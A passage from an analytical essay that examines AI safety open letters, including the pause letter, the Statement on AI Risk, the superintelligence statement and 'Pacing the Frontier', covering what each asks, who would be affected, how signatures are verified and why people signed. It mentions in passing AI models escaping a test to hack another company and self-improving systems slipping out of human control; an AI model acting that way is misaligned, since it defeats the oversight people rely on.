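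A later paragraph is more relevant to regulatory capture. It asks developers to work with policymakers on permanent rules, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. Tracking large clusters would mostly affect rich companies. Auditing and certification would be hardest on small developers unless the rules exempted them, and the letter mentions no exemptions. Liability could be a particular problem for developers of open models, who can't cut off a harmful user.

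The signatories who ran companies probably did not write these passages to serve their own interests. The institute's staff drafted the letter with Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

### A single sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement only implies that there is some risk of extinction and that it is serious enough to belong on that list. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both sign it.

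It has no addressee either. In a short preamble, the organisers explain that they wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared them, meaning that people know this and know that others know it too. A researcher who privately worries about extinction but expects colleagues to laugh may speak up after seeing the names of Hinton and Altman. According to a news report on techyes, the organisers kept the sentence short to avoid disagreement among the signatories.

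If every government had agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement the next day, nothing would have changed for the labs. Later effects would have depended on whether governments took the comparison to nuclear war or the one to pandemics seriously. Countries manage the danger of nuclear war with treaties and inspections, which would be a heavy burden on an AI lab. They prepare for pandemics largely with research and monitoring, which a lab might hardly notice. In the center's press release, Dan Hendrycks wrote that AI needed the same level of effort as nuclear war, but the executives had signed only the statement.

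Of the four texts, this one best fits the hype and reputation accounts, because an executive could sign it without promising anything. But the organisers, not the executives, set out to write something that almost any worried person could sign.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, makes a much stronger request. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It makes its factual claims in a separate paragraph of context, which states that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade and that people are concerned about consequences ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction.

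The statement doesn't name an addressee, although presumably only governments could enforce a prohibition. It also doesn't say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Its context paragraph defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can do so at "most" such tasks, a threshold that companies would reach sooner. The press release also quotes Russell, a signatory, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and Max Tegmark as saying that experts want a ban.

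What the labs would lose depends on who interprets the statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that he signed the statement as a narrow request that nobody do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. Critics who think superintelligence is many years away should therefore expect this request to have almost no effect on AI development in the next few years.

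Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, have worked out a much broader version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring official approval for any run above 10²². This limit is low enough that nobody could legally train another model, open or closed, on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can already download either model.

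They would also restrict research on better algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 81 times (3⁴) as much computation today.

This version would give existing labs some protection from competition, because they could keep selling models trained before the ban and no newcomer could legally train an equally large one. But they would lose more than they gained, since they could not build the more powerful models that investors are funding.

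Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, objected to what the statement might require in practice. He thought any concrete version of the policy would be much less appealing to sign, and he couldn't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". He also feared that enforcing it would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's example shows that a vague demand can be worth making, but it doesn't help a reader work out who would be worse off under this one.

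### Tools for pacing

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to help develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The request is modest, because no lab would have to slow down unless somebody later decided to use the tools.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds three claims in the letter: that frontier labs are close to fully automating AI research, that automation would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace it is a good response. IFP thinks rapid progress towards automation has empirical support, while the other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments. It points out that the letter gives no specific justification for any of the three.

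The letter's wording is more cautious than IFP's summary. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research, a claim that would be true even if the companies were wrong. They warned more firmly of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but didn't use the word "extinction."

The signatories also want the effort to build on existing work to monitor "frontier model releases". Monitoring releases is poorly suited to the danger they describe, because a lab can use a model to automate its research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

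People with very different views could sign this text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter's website that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Ball, who also signed, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. In Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, with progress still much faster than it is today. In the same post, Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, but endorsed the letter as written and thought it was probably close to the best possible for that level of consensus.

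### Soares and Zvi on the wording

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. He went through it clause by clause, and Zvi replied to each point.

The letter opens with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future", although this is "not guaranteed". Soares called this a strange way to report that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's safety, the authorities would close the bridge at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes. Zvi agreed that the opening sentence was the softest in the letter.

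Soares also disliked the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because that potential includes killing everyone. Zvi found this criticism too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside".

Soares says the phrase "address emerging risks" could mean two things. Readers will probably think of models that escape from a test and hack another company, while signatories may be thinking of machines that replace humanity. Zvi approves of this deliberate ambiguity.

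They disagreed more about "security measures". Soares considers them futile against a system that is rapidly improving itself, while Zvi thinks they would be necessary even if they weren't enough. Soares suspected that the authors mentioned existing monitoring to look as if they had things under control, whereas Zvi read the mention as a pitch to the White House.

Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi preferred this to the published version but supported the decision not to use it, because the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He thought the drafters had made the wording about as strong as they could without losing important signatories. Nobody outside the drafting process can check this without seeing the alternative wordings that potential signatories turned down.

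Ball opposed the prohibition but signed the request for tools, which is some evidence for Zvi's view. But his move to OpenAI in the meantime and the recent Hugging Face break-in may also have influenced him. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy and opposes stopping AI development called *Pacing the Frontier* the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable".

Weaker wording doesn't necessarily attract more signatures. The pause letter had 27,565 by May 2023 and the superintelligence statement now has more than 71,000, far more than *Pacing the Frontier*, which was only for employees of frontier labs. The Center for AI Safety called the superintelligence statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The softer texts gained the support of people who run the labs. That matters if a government is more likely to listen to Amodei and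 the chief scientist of OpenAI than to 70,000 members of the public.

Soares is right that the letter understates what some of its signatories believe, and a policymaker who reads only the text will be less worried than Thomas or Carroll. Zvi is probably right that a franker letter would have had fewer senior signatories. Soares assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording, and Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape it. None of this settles why the text is soft, because a company that wanted to avoid a binding commitment would have asked for much the same changes as an organiser who wanted more names.

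### Who would have to obey

The table shows whom each request would affect. For the superintelligence statement, "narrow" refers to Zvi's interpretation and "broad" to the MIRI proposal.

| Letter | Frontier labs | Small rivals | Open-weight developers | What the text leaves undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Free to train up to GPT-4's level, but might later have to pay for audits | The same limit, and possible liability for misuse | How to measure power, and whom to exempt from later rules |
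| Statement on AI Risk | No change | No change | No change | Every practical measure |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Loss of a stated goal, and on the broad version an end to large training runs | Little on the narrow version, official approval for medium-sized runs on the broad one | Little on the narrow version, a ban on matching some current open models on the broad one | Where the threshold lies, and who judges consensus |
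| Pacing the Frontier | No change until someone uses the tools | Depends on the tools | Depends on the tools | What to slow, by how much, and who decides |

None of the four requests singles out small companies or open models. This is evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which the labs use the letters themselves to propose rules against their competitors. The evidence is weaker in the case of *Pacing the Frontier*, because almost everything of commercial importance would come later.

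*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the research group AI Futures Project a week after the letter, shows how much the details matter. One of its several options would require frontier companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. An established lab with millions of customers could easily meet the 70% requirement, but a young lab still training its first model would need an exemption because it has no customers to serve.

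Another option would let companies use an AI model for their research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This would hurt the leading lab most, since its newest model is its main advantage, while a lab already a year behind would lose much less. A government could describe either rule as "pacing", even though the first would favour established labs and this one would help their rivals catch up.

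A third option is to limit risk, for example to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group prefers this option in principle but warns that a hostile government could abuse it more easily than a limit on computing power, which would apply equally to every frontier company.

The labs might also profit from slowing down together. Training new models is expensive, so if they all did less of it and used the spare chips to serve paying customers, they might all make more money, at least for a while. Competition law normally stops companies from making such a deal. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust as one difficulty in coordinating a slowdown. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has suggested an industry consortium with narrow exemptions from antitrust law, which could enforce coordinated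 delays.

A sincere lab would need such an exemption to slow down legally, but a cartel would want one too, so much depends on who sets the pace. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman wants the government to control both the tools and the decisions. That arrangement would be less useful to a cartel than a consortium run by the labs. The letter asks for government support but doesn't specify who would make the decisions.

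It doesn't mention open models either. Most are behind the frontier, so a rule for frontier development might not affect them. But Axios reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has reached frontier-level performance, and anyone can download it. People with enough chips could use such a model to automate AI research, and no auditor could keep track of all of them. An effective slowdown would probably have to restrict either the release of the strongest open models or access to chips. Because the text doesn't address this, OpenAI could support it four days after Nvidia's chief executive had persuaded OpenAI to sign a letter in favour of open models.

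Openness might make an agreement easier to enforce. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the letter, points out in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that the leading Chinese companies currently publish their models, so everyone would notice if they stopped. O'Callahan thinks this makes it easier for Americans to trust the Chinese labs than for the Chinese to trust American labs.

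## Who signed and how the signatures are checked

Anyone could sign the pause letter through a web form, and several people used it to sign as somebody else. An early list of signatories included Sam Altman and Bill Gates. In Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the Future of Life Institute, confirmed that both signatures were fake and said the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the letter went public, Altman's name appeared again, and the rapper Ja Rule seemed for a while to be the top signatory.

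The Guardian reported that the signatures of Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's Yann LeCun were also false, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter. The list had about 1,800 names at the time.

If Ja Rule's signature was also false, there were five known false names among 1,800, or less than 0.3%. The real rate was probably higher, because a fake software engineer is harder to notice than a fake Bill Gates and may never be found. False signatures in famous names do the most damage because journalists quote the names at the top. Altman and LeCun both criticised the letter in public, but anyone who trusted the list would have thought they supported it.

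### What each check proves

When a web form has no checks, a signature proves only that somebody typed a name. The form is quick and is meant to let people the organisers don't know sign, but this also makes the signatures less reliable.

Most organisers add email confirmation. They send a link to the address on the form and count the signature only if someone clicks it. This proves the signer controls the mailbox, so a prankster can no longer sign with Bill Gates's real address. But the prankster can still open a free mailbox in Gates's name, and one person with ten mailboxes can sign ten times.

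The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on AI in their field, has a stricter version. According to the declaration's *Verify by Email*, the link works once and expires after 20 minutes. The signer enters a display name only after clicking it. For a university address, the system suggests an editable affiliation and adds a badge with the university's domain to the published signature. The badge proves that the signer can read mail at that university, but not that the name next to it is theirs. A student could sign with a professor's name and get the same badge as the professor, unless a moderator noticed.

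Mathematicians can also log in with ORCID, a free registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier to distinguish them from others with the same name. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* recommends this route to anyone who has an ORCID account. The published signature then links to the person's ORCID profile, and the system takes the affiliation from the latest job or degree there. Logging in proves control of the account but not identity, because anyone can open an account and researchers fill in much of their own record. Readers can follow the link to check the profile. A real mathematician's profile usually lists years of publications, so an empty one is a reason for doubt.

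For a letter that only company staff may sign, the obvious check is to send a confirmation message to each signer's work email address. An OpenAI address, for example, is good evidence that someone works there, though contractors and interns may have one too. Former employees don't have one, so the organisers of a letter like Right to Warn, which former employees also signed, could not have relied on this check. The message also passes through the employer's mail system, so an employee who wants to stay anonymous might reasonably prefer another method.

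The Center for AI Safety built a system that required people who signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk to confirm their signatures from a work email address, and its staff checked doubtful cases by hand. On the page people saw after signing, the Center said only that it "may" check their address or contact them. At first, some genuine signatories overlooked the confirmation email, so their signatures didn't count until they found it.

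Organisers can also ask for proof of employment that they check by hand, such as a photograph of a staff badge. This works for people who avoid using their work email, but someone has to look at every picture. A volunteer who has never seen a real badge could accept a forged one, or a real one that a former employee forgot to return.

The strongest check is to contact the person directly, through a channel the organisers already know is genuine. It would have caught every false name above. It takes too long for 30,000 people, so organisers usually reserve it for prominent signatories. The Future of Life Institute now calls a signature "verified" only if its staff have been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public statement by the person that they signed. Its other published signatures go through email confirmation, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member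 of the vetting team.

Unlike all the other methods, a link to a public declaration doesn't require readers to trust the organisers. Several signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, including Dean Ball of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, announced on social media that they had signed, so anyone can confirm those names.

### Anonymous staff

Signatures on We Will Not Be Divided, the February 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI employees, were harder to check because people could sign anonymously. The organisers confirmed that each anonymous signer worked at one of the two companies and then deleted the identifying data, so neither a hacker nor a court could later get the names from them.

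The organisers logged three errors. One was a false signature, which they removed within ten minutes, and the other two were duplicates they had failed to detect. This is a very good record for a list that had about 450 signatures within its first days, but it can't be complete. After the organisers deleted an anonymous signatory's data, they couldn't check new signatures against it. Someone who signed anonymously, then signed by name a week later, could be counted twice without anyone knowing.

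They could have kept a hash of each work address, a scrambled version that is always the same for the same address. This would catch duplicates but protect people poorly, because an employer could hash every address in its staff directory and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents that for as long as the key stays secret. Deleting everything is cruder but safer, and it seems reasonable to accept a few duplicates when some of the signatories are afraid of their employer.

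Readers have to trust the organisers completely about an anonymous signatory, because they can't look the person up, ask whether the person really signed, or find out how senior the person is.

### Why the counts disagree

Published figures for the pause letter range from 30,000 signatures to more than 50,000. The Future of Life Institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (September 2023) gives the lower figure, which is consistent with the counter on the institute's website. The counter showed 27,565 in May 2023, and copies of the page show 31,810 and, in February 2026, 33,705.

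Sources that give the higher figure usually say that 50,000 people signed quickly. The institute's page can't have listed them all, because it showed little more than half that number by May 2023 and was still well short of 50,000 almost three years later. Most likely, the higher figure counts submitted forms and the lower one counts the signatures the institute published after checking them. If so, at least 16,000 submissions never appeared. Some of those people presumably never clicked the link in their email, and others signed twice or used a false name, but the totals don't show how many submissions were fake.

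"More than 30,000" is the better figure for people who endorsed the letter. The press release describes them all as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders", but the institute could not have known that from checking email addresses and filtering out spam.

Counts also go out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported 50,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement in autumn 2025. The figure later passed 71,000, and the statement's counter on the Future of Life Institute's website has since reached 134,015.

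Articles about *Pacing the Frontier* give different totals because it gained signatories quickly in its first week. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 for 28 July 2026. Zvi counted 1,224 the next day, Notebookcheck gave more than 1,290, and Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August.

### The first day's list

A text copy of the list from 28 July contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, each listed with an employer. The table groups them. The last column is based on a count of the anonymous entries under each employer and could be off by a percentage point or two.

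| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | about 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | about 17% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | about 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | about 18% |
| All others | 18 | 2% | 3 people |

A company's support for the letter doesn't reliably predict how often its employees signed anonymously. Google employees were about twice as likely as OpenAI employees to do so, and OpenAI had endorsed the letter while Google hadn't. But about a quarter of the Anthropic signatories were anonymous, although their chief executive had signed. At Meta, where the chief executive was complaining about "doom" on the same day, fewer than a fifth were. People may also have reasons to stay anonymous that are unrelated to their present employer, such as online abuse or a future job application.

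The OpenAI employee known online as Roon is listed among the 867 names under that pseudonym. According to a post that Zvi quotes, Roon signed with a real name, but the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon". This case is harmless, but it shows that a listed name can differ from the name the organisers checked.

Nearly all the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work at companies building frontier models. SiliconANGLE wrote that all of them do, but the list also includes a researcher from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and a consultant to Anthropic. The 18 people in the last row of the table include employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, and of the start-ups Thinking Machines and Inherent.

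Headlines that describe the signatories as AI researchers or "the people building" AI are less accurate. Besides the chief scientists, the list includes recruiters, account executives, a lawyer, a labour economist and a content producer. It is hard to tell what share of the signatories do research, because hundreds gave no job title and hundreds more are listed as "Member of Technical Staff", which can cover almost any job at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram and later ran product development at Anthropic, is listed under that title.

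The employer column also leaves out where people worked before. The first person on the list, John Schulman, is chief scientist of Thinking Machines, but he co-founded OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic. Counting his signature as a voice from a fourth company is therefore only partly right.

### What share of the staff signed

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask, a researcher who works on privacy and AI, published an estimate of how many people at each company had signed. Zvi reproduces the figures:

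| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. The three counts add up to 41 more than those in the text copy. Some people may have been counted twice, since some entries read "Google DeepMind, Google" and commenters' employers appear again beside their comments. The list was also growing that evening, and at one point the letter's own site showed a total 37 higher than the copy did. Whatever the cause, the difference hardly affects the shares, which would be 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9% with the text copy's numbers.

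The staff numbers are less certain. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, and some don't update them after leaving a job, while others have no profile. Cameron's article on Anthropic's IPO in November put the company's staff at around 5,300, a little below LinkedIn's figure for July. That would make Trask's share 10.3%, so "about one in ten" seems right.

There is no such check for OpenAI here, but even a large error in its employee count would not close the gap between the two companies. If a third of the people who list OpenAI on LinkedIn did not work there, the share of OpenAI staff who signed would rise to 5%, still about half of Anthropic's.

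The Google figure is the least reliable. Trask divided the 199 signatories listed under "Google" by 10,219, which can only be the staff of Google DeepMind. But the list puts everybody from Google under that name, including a security officer at Google Cloud, which rents out computers, and many software engineers who don't say which part of the company they work in. The 199 are about 0.1% of the more than 180,000 employees of Google's parent company.

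Neither share shows how many people at DeepMind signed, which is what most readers would want to know. The 1.9% figure is right only if every Google signatory works at DeepMind. If half of them do, it is about 1%. So it is best to treat 1.9% as an upper limit, at least for that first evening, and to be careful about ranking Google last. A company-wide count would put Google far behind Anthropic, but mainly because most Google employees don't work on frontier AI.

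Trask gave no share for Meta, where the same problem would arise.

Four per cent seems low compared with another letter by AI company staff. Within a few days of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in November 2023, about 700 of roughly 770 employees (91%) had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The two cases are not very similar, because in 2023 the whole company was in crisis, everyone knew about the letter, and employees had reason to think their jobs and shares depended on the outcome. Still, the OpenAI letter shows that nearly all the staff of a lab can sign something when they want to. *Pacing the Frontier* did not have that level of support on its first day, even at Anthropic.

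OpenAI's staff also signed in greater numbers when the company agreed with the letter. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reports that in February 2026 nearly 100 of them had signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits on military use, almost certainly *We Will Not Be Divided*. OpenAI had just made a deal with the Pentagon. Five months later, 330 signed *Pacing the Frontier* in a day. The letters covered different subjects and their organisers had different contacts, so the company's attitude can explain only some of the increase, and nobody knows how much.

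### People who did not sign

A missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* noted that Sam Altman did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but opposition to the letter's request was not the reason. In an interview published the same day, Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to give society time to catch up. OpenAI endorsed the letter and had helped with the wording.

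Three years earlier Altman had also not signed the pause letter, that time because he disagreed with it. We know this because he explained his objection; the missing signature alone would not have shown it.

Names missing from a letter on its first day can also mislead readers, because people may sign later. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival called Safe Superintelligence, were not among the prominent names on the first day, but both had signed within the week.

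The Center for AI Safety listed only the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk whom it considered notable enough, because its staff thought this would give the list more authority. Even notable people sometimes waited days to appear while the staff checked them. A colleague looking for names from their own university couldn't tell someone who was waiting to be checked from someone who had refused to sign.

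A whole company's absence is somewhat more informative. Zvi pointed out that SpaceX, which now owns Musk's lab xAI, was the one company conspicuously missing. If its employees were as willing to sign as Meta's, at least a few probably would have. But organisers find signatories through friends and former colleagues, and they may have had few contacts there.

The list of signatures doesn't show why an ordinary employee didn't sign. They may have disagreed with the letter, never heard of it, wanted something stronger, or been afraid to sign.

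### Who organised the letters and who paid

Organisers decide what a letter says, whom to ask to sign and whose name goes at the top, so their interests matter as well as the signatories'.

The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. Critics often call it "Musk-backed", and Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor. But in 2021 the institute received a much larger gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in coins worth about $665 million on paper. By 2023 it could afford to publish an open letter without Musk's money. This makes it less likely that the institute wrote the pause letter to serve Musk's commercial interests, though he may still have signed it for commercial reasons.

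The Center for AI Safety, which organised the Statement on AI Risk and the MisAnthropic Statement, got millions of dollars in its early years from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Yet the center organised a public attack on Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading, which is hard to explain if those financial ties mean it works for Anthropic's benefit.

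Two other nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Notebookcheck. This matters when judging commercial motives, because so many executives signed the letter that readers could easily think the labs had written it for themselves.

Encode seems unlikely to be a front for OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, publicly accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, a California law on transparency in frontier AI. Encode had three full-time employees at the time. Less than ten months later, OpenAI endorsed a letter that Encode had helped to organise. OpenAI still had some influence on the wording, so most likely outsiders started the letter and at least one company negotiated over it.

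The organisers also know one another. In October 2023 Encode, then called Encode Justice, wrote a joint open letter with the Future of Life Institute asking for three specific AI policies in the US. Some of the letters that appear every few months come from the same few nonprofits, which ask an overlapping group of people to sign again. The signatures are still real, but the number of letters is a poor measure of how fast concern is spreading.

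The employees who signed Right to Warn and the staff letter on SB 1047 spoke mainly about their own industry and needed little money to do it. A letter with a dozen signatories requires a web page and a few evenings spent discussing the wording.

### Weighing the names

People with very different interests signed the Statement on AI Risk. They include the heads of AI companies Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and university professors such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Geoffrey Hinton signed in the same month he left Google. The Center for AI Safety describes the signatories as "AI experts and public figures".

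A reader who suspects commercial motives can exclude everyone employed by an AI lab, and Hinton and Bengio would still be on the list. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks with LeCun, who worked for Meta and disagreed with the warning. The warning therefore has serious support from people who don't depend on a lab's success. The company heads' signatures are informative in a different way, because they show that the heads were willing to put their names to the warning.

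Almost everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* works for a lab, because the organisers wanted to show what insiders think. The signatories therefore have a stake in the issue. A reader who doubts their motives has to look for support elsewhere, for instance among academics who have made the same argument.

Academics aren't perfectly independent either. Many have had grants from technology companies or from the foundations that fund the letters, and a professor who is famous for a warning has a reputation tied to it. But Russell's salary doesn't depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

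How much a signer's expertise counts depends on the claim. A research lead at OpenAI has seen the company's unreleased models, and so can judge better than almost any professor whether AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research. But the same research lead may know very little about inspections and diplomacy, which bear on whether the US and China could verify a slowdown. A recruiter at Anthropic is no authority on either question, though the recruiter's signature is still evidence that worry at the company extends beyond its researchers.

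Seniority is harder to weigh. Senior people see more of the evidence, and more readers will notice if they turn out to be wrong. But they also have more to gain from a favourable rule, and they can stop the company's work, which an engineer can't. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, whom The Next Web quotes. The executives answer that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else, which may well be true. Sinofsky's complaint doesn't apply to the hundreds of signatories who don't run a company. An engineer has fewer ways to act on a worry, and signing a letter is one of them.

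Agreement between competitors should also carry some weight. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the industry has "many bitter rivalries" and that consensus across them is a warning to take seriously. Such consensus is evidence against the theory that one lab is using a letter to get ahead of the others, because OpenAI's staff would be unlikely to sign a letter that helped only Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against the theory that the big labs want to keep out everyone else, because there their interests align. Signatures from weaker competitors would be more persuasive on that point, and *Pacing the Frontier* has 18 from outside the big four.

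Signatories' financial stakes would be the most useful thing to know, but no list includes them. The employer is a rough substitute, since Google's shares depend less on AI than Anthropic's do, but stakes also vary enormously within a company. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 may own a hundred times as much as someone who joined last spring, and an employee who has promised to give the shares away looks the same on the list as one who plans to keep the money.

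## What signatories and other researchers say when asked

A list of signatories shows who endorsed a text but not why, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. Their answers are better evidence of what worries them than of whether money played a part, because someone with a commercial motive may hide it or be unaware of it.

In spring 2023, two computer science students at MIT emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They interviewed 21 of the respondents, and the rest answered in writing.

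Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most didn't share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at a Northeastern University institute, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up."

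This is a problem for the simplest sincere reading, that people sign because they believe the warning. Vardi was worried, but mostly about what AI was already doing to politics and jobs. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told the students. So not every one of the pause letter's 33,000 signatures should be counted as a prediction of catastrophe.

### What the early signatories wanted

All the respondents thought AI was developing too fast, but they hoped the letter would influence different people. Some hoped it would influence developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought companies were unlikely to pause because they didn't trust one another to do the same. Lab employees gave much the same explanation in *Pacing the Frontier* three years later,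 but it is harder to dismiss as a company's excuse when it comes from a professor.

Others hoped to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought only a letter like this could have attracted so much attention from journalists and regulators.

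Many simply wanted the public to notice. Vardi valued the letter because it was the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with the publicity even if the pause failed. James Koppel, who trains software engineers and was one of the few respondents worried mainly about extinction, would have done a lot to persuade even one person to take that risk more seriously.

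These signatories were being strategic. They didn't expect anyone to grant the request, but they endorsed it for its side effects. But it is hard to see how a professor of robot ethics would make money from those effects.

Their worries also bear on the accusation that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. Most interviewees brought up job losses, and several worried about misinformation, fraud, and a few companies gaining too much power. Winfield was angry that technology companies pay content moderators in poor countries so little and give them no psychological support. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors had accused the letter of neglecting several of these problems, but these signatories cared about them a great deal. The accusation therefore fits the text of the letter better than it fits the people who signed it.

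They disagreed about remedies as much as about dangers, though nobody thought the free market alone could be trusted with AI. Perilli wanted OpenAI to let outsiders examine its data and training methods, but didn't want it to stop what it was doing. Koppel thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance it would wipe out humanity.

The study has several weaknesses. Three quarters of the people the students contacted didn't take part, and those who did may have had more to say, or more doubts to explain. MIT is overrepresented because of the extra emails. One interviewee, a former Microsoft vice-president, hadn't signed the letter. The students wrote the paper as coursework, and they clearly sympathised with the signatories, since they ended it by urging their own field to slow down.

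Struckman and Kupiec also let every interviewee read and approve how the paper represented them. This protects well against misquotation, but it also gave anyone who had admitted to an embarrassing motive a chance to reconsider. The written questionnaires had no questions about shares, consulting work or rival companies. Many respondents were academics, so the study provides little evidence about the motives of people who work for AI companies.

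### Seventy comments by lab staff

Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could add a comment, which the organisers published alongside the name of the signatory's employer. As of 28 July 2026, 70 of the first 1,134 signatories (6%) had commented. Five of those 70 (7%) were anonymous, compared with almost a quarter of all signatories.

Meta's signatories were the most likely to leave a comment. Fourteen of the 62 did so (23%), compared with 8% at Google, 5% at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. Perhaps employees at OpenAI and Anthropic felt less need to justify signing because their companies had endorsed the letter. The organisers may also have asked some people at Meta for a comment.

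The table sorts the comments by four reasons. A reason counts if the comment states it, and one comment can count under several. The rules are:

- Competitive pressure: a race, competition or commercial incentives make developers hurry, or nobody can slow down alone.
- Loss of control: people may be unable to understand or control AI systems, or AI could destroy or disempower humanity.
- Need for preparation: the tools or the option to slow down should be ready in case they are needed.
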